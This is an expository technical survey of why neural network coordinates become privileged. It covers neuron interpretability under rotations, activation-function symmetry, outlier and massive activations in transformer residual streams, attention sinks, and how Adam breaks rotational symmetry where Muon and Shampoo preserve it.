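The algebra leaves open whether trained networks align concepts with their neurons. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2014) found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier that uses ReLU. A unit in such a network is a neuron that computes the same feature at every position in an image.

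Bau and colleagues used images in which people had labelled colours, textures, objects and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They divided the overlap between these places and a concept's labelled pixels by the total area the two covered. If this ratio exceeded 0.04, the unit counted as a detector for that concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected. Human raters accepted these labels for 71% of the interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

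Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer in a network trained to recognise scenes. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a drop in both.

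The rotation destroyed no information. In the longer study, the researchers froze the lower layers and retrained the top ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. Two sets of activations can therefore be equally useful even if the individual coordinates of one match far more concepts than those of the other.

However, no setting of AlexNet's weights produces the rotated network, because the rotation comes after the ReLU and would need an extra matrix that AlexNet doesn't have. Reordering units doesn't change the number of detected concepts, and neither does scaling a unit by a positive factor, because its top-0.5% threshold scales equally. The count is therefore the same for all weight settings related by these ReLU symmetries.

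If the ReLU causes the alignment, removing it should remove the advantage of single units. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three ImageNet classifiers built from residual blocks, which add their output to their input as transformer blocks do:

- A standard ResNet-50 applies a ReLU after each addition. The share of interpretable units fell as they rotated the activations away from the unit axes.
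- They trained a second ResNet-50 without this ReLU, which reached 76.1% accuracy. Rotation had no effect on its share of interpretable units.
- ConvNeXt, a newer design, also has no activation function at this point. Its share rose with rotation.

Comparing the two ResNets is most informative, since ConvNeXt differs from them in many other ways. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so removing the ReLU didn't make random directions as interpretable as the original units. The result is also relevant to transformers, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on their residual stream either.

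Results from inside the residual blocks fit the theory less well. In both ResNets, the share of interpretable units in these blocks tended to rise with rotation, which Godfrey and colleagues call surprising. Most convolutions there feed into a ReLU, so a nearby ReLU doesn't guarantee that units are more interpretable than random directions.

Training choices also affect how well units match concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adding batch normalisation to AlexNet sharply reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's activations over a batch of images, and the researchers suspect that this makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. AlexNet has ReLUs with or without batch normalisation, so the ReLU alone doesn't determine how well units match concepts.

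### Rotation penalties and stitched networks

Godfrey and colleagues also checked that later layers can undo a change from the ReLU group but not a general rotation. They trained a five-layer image classifier to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At one layer, they transformed the weights before the ReLU by either a random reordering with positive scalings or a random rotation. They then froze everything up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Over ten trials, the rotation reduced accuracy much more, as expected from the algebra.

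The symmetries might also explain how separately trained networks differ. To test this, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. They placed a small "stitching" layer between the two halves and trained only that layer. If the networks differed only by a ReLU symmetry, a stitching layer that reorders and rescales units would join them without losing accuracy.

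The experiment used 32 pairs of five-layer networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%. An unrestricted linear stitching layer nearly matched the original accuracy. A stitching layer that could only reorder and rescale units stayed within 10 percentage points of the original accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. It also did much better than a rank-1 matrix, even though a rank-1 matrix has 2n − 1 free parameters for n units and the restricted layer has only n scalings.

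Reorderings and scalings therefore account for much of the difference between these networks, but the remaining gap shows that their neurons don't match one to one. Inside the residual blocks of the smaller ResNet-20, the restricted layer did worse than even low-rank matrices. It also did badly between the blocks of vision transformers, where no activation function singles out the axes.

### Changing the activation function

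Image classifiers contain many things that could favour particular axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), George Bird isolated the activation function in small autoencoders, which compress an input into a narrow layer and reconstruct it. He applied tanh along directions other than the standard axes, including 48 directions in a 24-dimensional layer of one network. He used no normalisation, and trained with momentum gradient descent because optimizers such as Adam can also favour particular axes.

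Bird measured where activations cluster by sweeping a cone of about 26 degrees around planes spanned by pairs of axes and counting the activations inside it. After training, but not before, the counts peaked where the cone passed the directions along which tanh acted. The peaks contained about 90% of the test images in some planes and almost none in many others. In another network, he compared the axes along which the activation function acted with random axes and the standard ones. Neither alternative gave a comparable signal, so the clusters had moved with the activation function.

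A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), removed the special directions altogether. Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that acts only on a vector's length:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖

The two functions agree along every neuron axis, but the second commutes with all rotations. It multiplies x by a factor that depends only on the length of x, which rotations don't change.

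The networks had an 18-dimensional middle layer and learned to reconstruct CIFAR images. With ordinary tanh, activations gathered into narrow beams along the axes or diagonally between them, while they stayed spread out with the rotation-symmetric version. Bird counted about 200,000 activations close to the planes spanned by pairs of axes with ordinary tanh, and 2,000 with the rotation-symmetric version. Each total sums the counts for 153 planes and can include the same image many times, so the totals don't measure the share of images near an axis. The hundredfold difference is still hard to explain by chance, and a comparison of two kinds of leaky ReLU gave a similar contrast.

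In these autoencoders, the activation function came after the layer that Bird measured, so it couldn't have pushed the activations towards the axes directly. Training must have arranged them to suit the function. Some deeper networks with the rotation-symmetric function also formed clusters, but these generally didn't line up with the axes. Bird attributes these clusters to the data.

In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026), Bird builds networks using only such activation functions. Each one multiplies a vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. RMSNorm without its gains has the same form, so rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. A hidden layer of this kind is nonlinear, but its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

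Bird uses this freedom to simplify the connections between layers. Any weight matrix W can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ is zero off its diagonal. He moves Q into the preceding weights and R into the following ones, leaving only Λ, which connects each coordinate to just one coordinate in the next layer. In 20 image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, this changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. Bird didn't test whether such networks can perform comparably to standard ones. But these networks show that a nonlinearity makes neurons special only if it acts on coordinates separately.

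### Does a special neuron carry one concept?

A network's intertwiner groups depend on its architecture, not on what it has learned. An untrained ReLU network has the same groups as a trained one, although its neurons don't yet represent anything. Symmetry can therefore show that "neuron 17" refers to something definite, but not that this neuron represents a single concept.

Superposition is one reason an individual neuron might not correspond to a single feature. This is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two ReLU neurons, A and B, represents colour words as (1, 0), legal citations as (0, 1) and French text as (0.71, 0.71). Neuron A then responds to colour words and French text, and neuron B responds to legal citations and French text.

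The next layer can still distinguish the three features by taking the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction, subtracting 0.71 and applying a ReLU. If only one feature is present, its detector gives 0.29 and the others give zero. But if a colour word and a legal citation occur together, the activation is (1, 1), and the detector for French wrongly gives 0.71. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. This scheme is compatible with a fully privileged basis, since the layer's symmetries are still just reorderings and positive scalings of its neurons.

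In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in image networks that were more interpretable than neurons. They examined a layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet-50 and scored each direction by how much its five most strongly activating images resembled one another. Directions they found by clustering the activations scored higher than the neurons, even when they used only the more interpretable half of the neurons.

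The score is rough. It measures similarity using a second image network, whose agreement with human judgements reached at most 0.71 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Clustering also favours directions whose top images are alike, and such directions score higher.

These results don't contradict those of Bau and colleagues, who compared neurons with random directions, whereas Klindt and colleagues compared them with directions chosen to fit the data. Neurons can be much better than random directions and still worse than the best ones. The results from Bird's autoencoders were also mixed. Some directions along which tanh acted seemed to track a single idea, such as the presence of sky or water, but he picked these examples by hand, and other directions showed no such pattern.

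Language models also contain both kinds of neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on small sets of MLP neurons in seven transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text. In early layers, many features were spread over combinations of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same MLP layer. A human rater found the autoencoder's directions much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which was which. The layer used ReLU, so its neurons were exactly the directions that Theorem 3.3 singles out.

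## Why do a few residual-stream coordinates carry very large values?

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that a few coordinates in large language models carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. These outlier coordinates make models harder to store at low precision, because the number range has to stretch to fit them and everything else gets rounded coarsely. They are also unexpected in a transformer's residual stream. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream, and we can rotate it without changing the model's function, so its coordinates should be no more special than random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues asked why the large values line up with the axes, whatever purpose they serve.

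### A test for alignment with the axes

Suppose a model represents a feature along a random direction in a residual stream with d dimensions. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so a typical entry has size about 1/√d, or about 0.028 when d is 1,280. If the feature adds a vector of length 100, a typical coordinate changes by about 2.8, and the largest change is usually only around 10. If the feature lay along a coordinate axis instead, one coordinate would change by 100 and the others wouldn't change.

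Elhage and colleagues built a test on this difference. They treat the d entries of one token's activation vector as a sample and compute its kurtosis:

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

where μ is the mean of the entries. Fourth powers give extreme entries much more weight than squares do, so a few very large entries raise the result sharply.

To calculate the kurtosis we should expect without special axes, we can draw feature directions at random. The standard method is to fill a vector with independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance and scale it to length 1. This makes all directions equally likely, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of such vectors. In a wide stream the scaling factor hardly varies, so the entries of a random direction are almost exactly Gaussian. An activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a weighted sum of independent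 Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so the activation's entries look like d draws from a single Gaussian. If that Gaussian has variance σ², the mean fourth power is 3σ⁴, and the kurtosis is 3σ⁴/σ⁴ = 3.

An outlier changes this quickly. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, add one coordinate of size α to Gaussian entries with variance 1. For large d, their formula is approximately

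kurtosis ≈ (3 + 6α²/d + α⁴/d) / (1 + α²/d)²

With 1,280 dimensions, a single coordinate 20 times the typical size gives a kurtosis of about 75. As that coordinate grows relative to the others, the kurtosis approaches the number of dimensions. Wider models can therefore reach higher values, which makes it risky to compare kurtosis between models of different widths.

A kurtosis far above 3 is evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out. If every axis carried its own feature, and the features' strengths varied like independent Gaussians with the same variance, the coordinates would be meaningful and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this case is unlikely, because they expect many features to be absent from most inputs. The test also measures only size, so it can't show that a large coordinate represents anything.

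### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 for any token in a test batch of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated them.

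Outliers can form without LayerNorm's mean subtraction and separate gains, which were an obvious possible cause because they depend on the axes. Another model, trained with a form of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates and so favors no particular set of axes, performed as well as the original. Its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested rounding error as another cause. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so it could be useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. If the trained model depended on this separation, the random rotation of its weights described earlier should have raised the loss noticeably, but it barely did. This rules out rounding during the forward pass, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

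To test that possibility, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation for every read and its inverse for every write, while the other used an independent rotation for each read and write. Neither arrangement limits the functions a model can compute, and both models reached about the same loss as the original.

In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. The researchers then measured the activations after the rotation, just before the MLP weights. The tails were about as heavy as in the original model when the rotation was shared, but small and mostly confined to early layers when the rotations were independent.

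The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weight matrices, not those of the stream. This is strong evidence against rounding error as the cause, because training worked equally well when the stream and the weights had unrelated axes. The independent rotations also show that a single layer has only a small effect. Large outliers form when many layers share the same axes.

Adam remained the most likely cause. It gives each weight its own step size, based on that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the basis in which the weights are expressed. But Elhage and colleagues had reached this conclusion by ruling out other causes, without training a model with a different optimizer. They held it tentatively and allowed for an "additional, as-yet-unidentified, mechanism".

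### Replacing Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient and favours no axes, so training the same model once with Adam and once with SGD directly tests the optimizer's role. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but both runs reached the same loss, so the difference isn't a sign that the SGD model had learned less.

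Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp keeps Adam's separate step size for each weight but drops its momentum. The high kurtosis of activations in models trained with RMSProp suggests that separate step sizes are enough to produce outliers.

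OrthoAdam, an optimizer introduced by Kaul and colleagues, isolates the role of the axes better than SGD does. For each set of weights, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q and keeps it fixed during training. At every step it multiplies the gradient by Q, computes Adam's running averages and update in the rotated coordinates, and multiplies the update by Qᵀ before applying it. The method is still Adam, but its preferred axes no longer coincide with those of the weights.

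In the comparison above, this raised perplexity by 0.2 points. Longer runs showed no such increase. In the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a change to the attention. Its perplexity was 13.33 and its kurtosis for tokens after the first was 3.0, compared with 13.44 and 351.9 for a standard model trained with Adam. OrthoAdam requires extra computation because every step includes multiplications by Q and Qᵀ.

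However, rotating the optimizer doesn't remove outliers from an otherwise standard transformer. All the models in the table had a single normalisation gain and the modified attention. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own RMSNorm gain, the kurtosis went back up to 380.9. It was 188.4 with LayerNorm and 323.0 with standard attention.

Removing LayerNorm's separate gains made no difference in Elhage and colleagues' model, but Adam still favoured the axes. In Kaul and colleagues' models, rotating Adam made little difference as long as the separate gains remained. Either Adam or the separate gains seems to be enough to produce outliers, so testing them one at a time can make it look as if neither causes them.

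### Training with Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales each gradient matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry, so it doesn't favour the axes in the way Adam does. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used it to train models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
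|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all matrices | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, a single normalisation gain and an embedding projection | 0.04 |

A common way to use Muon, shown in the second row, barely reduced the outliers. Embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so an optimizer that favours the coordinate axes when training them can affect every later layer. Using Muon everywhere reduced the outliers much more but still left a high value.

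The embedding projection in the last row is a learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream, with another before the unembedding. It lets the stream's axes differ from those of the embeddings, even though Adam still trains the embeddings. Excess kurtosis stayed above 60 with only one of the two architectural changes.

The full recipe had almost no effect on ordinary performance, with an average score of 41.4 on ten benchmarks compared with 41.5 for Adam. When the researchers rounded weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits, the recipe scored 37.5 and Adam scored 26.8. They also trained a model with this recipe on a trillion tokens, and it stayed free of outliers. A language model of this size can therefore be capable without large values in single coordinates.

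### Large tokens and large coordinates

An outlier coordinate is a residual-stream coordinate that has a large value for many tokens. A large token, usually the first in a text, has a much longer vector than other tokens. The two often occur together, and researchers use the term "massive activations" for the most extreme values, which occur in the outlier coordinates of large tokens.

If we rotate the residual stream, a long vector keeps its length but generally loses its large coordinates. Explaining why the first token's vector is long therefore doesn't explain why a few coordinates hold most of that length.

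Many explanations of long vectors start from attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a head's attention although they carry little information. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. Because softmax shares add up to 1, a head must distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant, and the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. When they let the first ten tokens all attend to one another, the fifth token became the sink instead.

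Their change to attention, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where sᵢ is the head's score for token i. The shares can now add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues trained models of 130 million parameters with every combination of optimizer and attention, and measured kurtosis separately for the first token and the rest:

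| Optimizer and attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 models, removing the attention sink mainly affected the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly affected the others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier coordinates are unrelated problems. The Llama 2 results don't separate the two so cleanly, because OrthoAdam had no effect in those models until softmax-1 also removed the sink.

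The high values with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax are also hard to explain. Softmax compares tokens and never acts on individual coordinates of the stream, and these models had a single normalisation gain. If nothing else favoured the axes, the first token's long vector should have pointed in a random direction, with a kurtosis near 3. Something in these models still favours the axes.

Adam may affect the length of the first token's vector as well as its direction. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained three-layer transformers on an artificial task. Most characters were drawn with fixed probabilities that depended on the previous character, but after certain trigger characters the model had to copy an earlier character. With Adam, the first token's vector kept growing during training. With SGD, the attention sink remained but the vector didn't become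 unusually long. Replacing softmax with ReLU removed both the sink and the unusual growth. The first token's vector also grew steadily in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, but Guo and colleagues had no SGD-trained version to compare it with.

Results from larger models also show that attention sinks don't require outliers. Park and colleagues found sinks in their outlier-free models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) could suppress either sinks or massive activations without making a model worse at predicting text.

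Sun and colleagues also traced how massive activations arise in open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks add the large values, which stay in the residual stream until a few late blocks add nearly equal values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the MLP in layer 7 adds these values, and the MLPs in the last two of the 36 layers cancel them.

In Llama 2 7B, the gated MLP acts as an amplifier. For the tokens concerned, its SiLU nonlinearity hardly changes its input, so each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. The output in an affected coordinate k is then roughly

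λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a particular direction and λₖ is very large. The direction s is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they become large together and in almost fixed ratios.

Because the large values keep fixed ratios to one another, they always form a vector along the same direction. A rotated copy of the model would produce an equally long vector, but spread over many coordinates. The amplifier therefore explains why the vector is long and why its large coordinates rise together, but not why its direction lies so close to a few axes.

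*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the large values appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer as the sink in Llama. Later layers can't influence earlier ones while a model processes a text, so in GPT-2 and Pythia the sink doesn't directly produce the large values. Training could still favour large values because later heads use them to form a sink.

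### Residual connections

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam et al., 2026) argues that the architecture is a cause, because residual connections (also called skip connections) preserve outliers that would otherwise average out.

Suppose the coordinates are independent and each has excess kurtosis κ. If a layer replaces every coordinate with an evenly weighted mixture of all d of them, the excess kurtosis falls to κ/d, for the same reason that averages of many independent numbers become Gaussian. With 1,024 coordinates, that leaves about a thousandth of it. A residual connection instead keeps the old coordinate and adds something to it. If the addition is Gaussian and has the same variance as the coordinate, a quarter of the excess kurtosis remains, and more remains if the addition is smaller.

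The researchers tested this on language models with 24 layers. In models with residual connections, excess kurtosis kept rising during training with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It rose less with KL Shampoo, which rescales gradients using whole matrices, but the tails stayed heavy. Models without residual connections kept excess kurtosis near zero when trained with KL Shampoo from orthogonal starting weights. These models averaged 43.5% on eight benchmarks, versus 45.2% for the residual models trained with KL Shampoo.

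Residual connections alone can't be enough to produce the large values. Kurtosis stayed close to 3 in the SGD models, which had residual connections, and in the residual stream of the two models that Elhage and colleagues trained with fixed rotations. More likely, residual connections preserve a preference for certain axes that comes from elsewhere. They also make all layers use the same axes, which Elhage and colleagues found to be important for large outliers.

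Heavy tails remained with KL Shampoo, which suggests that something other than Adam's separate step sizes can cause the preference for particular coordinates. Normalisation gains are a plausible candidate, given the results with OrthoAdam and Muon. Ji and colleagues' comparison can't completely isolate the effect of residual connections either, because their deep models without these connections were difficult to train with AdamW.

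### Which coordinates become large?

A preference for the axes doesn't determine which coordinates become very large. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The sink token's three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in the standard copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Every run produced a few very large coordinates, but which ones they were depended on the seed.

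In the standard copy, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so until the end. If the pattern forms this early, changing the optimizer after pretraining should make little difference. Consistent with this, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with Muon instead of Adam gave slightly lower activation kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two.

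McClendon and colleagues also studied what keeps the large coordinates large. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so the gradient must counteract it for a coordinate to keep its size. They measured this opposing push on the weights that write to each large coordinate, as a fraction of the weights' size. The push from the raw gradient was about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01, but it exceeded the decay rate after Adam's rescaling, which amplifies small but persistent gradients. For randomly chosen coordinates, the push stayed near zero. The measurement doesn't explain why some large coordinates later shrank, since their push was similar to that of those that stayed large.

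The large values may help during training by reducing the gradient at the sink token. Many later tokens attend to this token, so their gradients accumulate there, and normalisation divides the accumulated gradient by the size of the token's vector. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a model with 51 million parameters by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the size of the whole vector, regardless of which coordinate they removed. Since rotations preserve that size, the benefit would be the same if the large values were spread over all the vector's coordinates.

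Outlier coordinates can also compensate for one another's removal. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m's training, removing any one of the top three reduced the share of attention on the sink token by at most 0.015. Removing all three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

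## How does an optimizer break a symmetry that the loss respects?

Models trained with Adam develop outlier coordinates in a residual stream that we could rotate without changing the loss, so the loss can't explain why the outliers lie along those axes. Adam's update rule depends on the choice of axes, as an example with two weights shows.

### Two weights and one step

The gradient g has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights w against it, with a small learning rate η:

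w ← w − ηg

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The square, the square root and the division all act on each entry separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) writes several simpler optimizers as special cases of Adam. One of them, signSGD, drops both averages, so only the sign of each gradient entry remains.

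On Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient g and v̂ equals g². If we ignore ε, Adam divides each entry of g by its own size, which leaves only the sign. For the gradient (3, 1), gradient descent steps along (−3, −1) and Adam steps along (−1, −1).

If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the new coordinates. Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so Adam's step depends on the coordinates even though the point and the loss are the same. Gradient descent gives (3, 1) in both cases.

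Adam treats rotations differently from reorderings because it squares each entry of the gradient. Squaring (3, 1) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (5.66, 7.07), while rotating first and then squaring gives (2, 8). Reordering the entries or flipping their signs doesn't cause this mismatch, because a square doesn't depend on the sign and Adam keeps a separate average for each entry. Adam therefore preserves the symmetries of a GELU block, which are all reorderings, but breaks the continuous symmetries of attention heads and the residual stream.

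### Which update rules pass the test?

An optimizer is equivariant under a group of transformations if applying any one of them to the starting weights transforms the weights at every later step in the same way. If the transformations are weight symmetries, the original and transformed runs compute the same function throughout training.

In some models, the output depends on two matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ. Multiplying both on the right by a rotation Q leaves the product unchanged. If D is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, the gradient with respect to U is DV. After the rotation it is DVQ, so it rotates along with U, and gradient descent with learning rate η moves UQ to (U − ηDV)Q.

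However, gradient descent is not equivariant under stretches. If the output depends on the product of two numbers u and v, we can double u and halve v without changing it. The gradient with respect to u is then half as large, but it would have to be twice as large for training from the rescaled weights to stay equivalent to training from the original ones. Gradient descent therefore breaks the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons and all of an attention head's general linear symmetry except the rotations. *Dead Directions* (2026) constructs a version of Adam that is equivariant under ReLU rescalings.

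For rotations, Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives an exact test of rules that use only the current gradient. Let G be the gradient of U or V, and let Φ(G) be the update. Then Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q holds for every rotation Q exactly when

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ) G

for some function H whose value is a matrix. Any rule of this form passes because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the final G supplies the Q.

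The proof of the converse uses a reflection that flips every direction perpendicular to the rows of G. The reflection leaves G unchanged, so an equivariant rule must give an update that the reflection also leaves unchanged. Each row of the update must therefore be a linear combination of the rows of G, so the update equals some matrix times G. Two gradients with the same GGᵀ differ only by a rotation, so this matrix can depend only on GGᵀ. Singh adapts this argument from earlier work on equivariant functions.

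If G has a single row, such as (3, 1), then GGᵀ is the number 10. An equivariant rule can set the length of the step, but the step must lie along (3, 1). Adam steps along (1, 1), so it is not equivariant.

Singh separately checks several optimizers that also use past gradients. Momentum preserves rotational symmetry because an average of past gradients rotates as each gradient does. Scalar-Adam also preserves it, because it replaces Adam's separate averages of squared gradients with a single average over all weights. That average depends only on the gradient's length, which rotation doesn't change.

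Muon factors its momentum matrix as AΣBᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, so the update is ABᵀ. Rotating the momentum matrix on the right changes only Bᵀ, so the update rotates in the same way. Implementations approximate ABᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication, and this approximation is also equivariant.

Shampoo keeps two sums over past gradients, L = ΣGGᵀ and R = ΣGᵀG, and updates the weights with L⁻¹ᐟ⁴ G R⁻¹ᐟ⁴. The rotation leaves L unchanged and turns R into QᵀRQ, so the update again gains a factor of Q.

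Adam, RMSProp, signSGD and Lion are not equivariant under rotations. On its first step, each applies a fixed nonlinear function to individual entries of the gradient, and Singh proves that no such function can be equivariant. Adafactor is not equivariant either, because it saves memory by storing only the row and column sums of the squared gradients, and multiplying the gradient matrix on the right by a rotation changes the column sums.

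A model "trained with Muon" is usually trained partly with Adam. Orvieto and Gower note that large Muon runs use it for the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation parameters. This is consistent with the outliers that remained in such models.

### Recovering a hidden matrix

The test predicts whether two equivalent starting points stay equivalent, but not what kind of solution an optimizer reaches. Singh studied the solutions optimizers reach on a problem with a known answer, recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its entries. The estimate was a product UVᵀ, with U and V both 40 × 40, so infinitely many products fitted the sums, including many with a much higher rank.

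The table gives averages over three random seeds. The error is the solution's distance from the hidden matrix, divided by that matrix's size, and the effective rank estimates how many directions the solution spreads over. Signum is signSGD with momentum.

| Optimizer | Equivariant under rotations | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
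| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Every equivariant optimizer did better than every non-equivariant one. Gradient descent does well here because, from a small initialization, each direction of UVᵀ grows in proportion to its current size. Gradient descent therefore fits the strongest directions first and can match the data before the weak ones have grown much. Adam weakens this ordering because it enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients.

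The division isn't as clean in other settings. With twice as many steps and a slowly falling learning rate, signum recovered matrices of size 64 to 256 almost exactly. Shampoo, with one of its settings left untuned, did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes. Singh also built an equivariant rule that grows weak directions quickly, and its error was 0.61, higher than Adam's. Equivariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the low-rank answer. The other seven optimizers in the table did separate into the two predicted groups at every size, by average error.

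Muon's perfect score depends on the target. Gradient descent did better than Muon when more than about 4% of the hidden matrix's squared size lay outside its three main directions.

### How much of the gap comes from the broken symmetry?

Adam and scalar-Adam differ only in what they divide by. Adam uses √v̂ + ε, which is different for every weight, and scalar-Adam uses a shared number s. Singh blended the two by dividing by

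(√v̂ + ε)ᵖ · (s + ε)¹⁻ᵖ

As p fell from 1 to 0, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and finally 0.201. But lowering p both makes the step sizes more equal and, at p = 0, restores the symmetry.

To separate these effects, Singh tried one step size per row of U and V. A rotation on the right mixes entries within a row but not between rows, so it preserves each row's sum of squares. This variant is therefore equivariant, although its step sizes still differ between rows. It reached an error of 0.461, closing about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that 30% to the broken symmetry and the rest to unequal step sizes. But sharing a step size within each row also makes the step sizes less unequal, so the 30% doesn't measure the effect of the broken symmetry alone.

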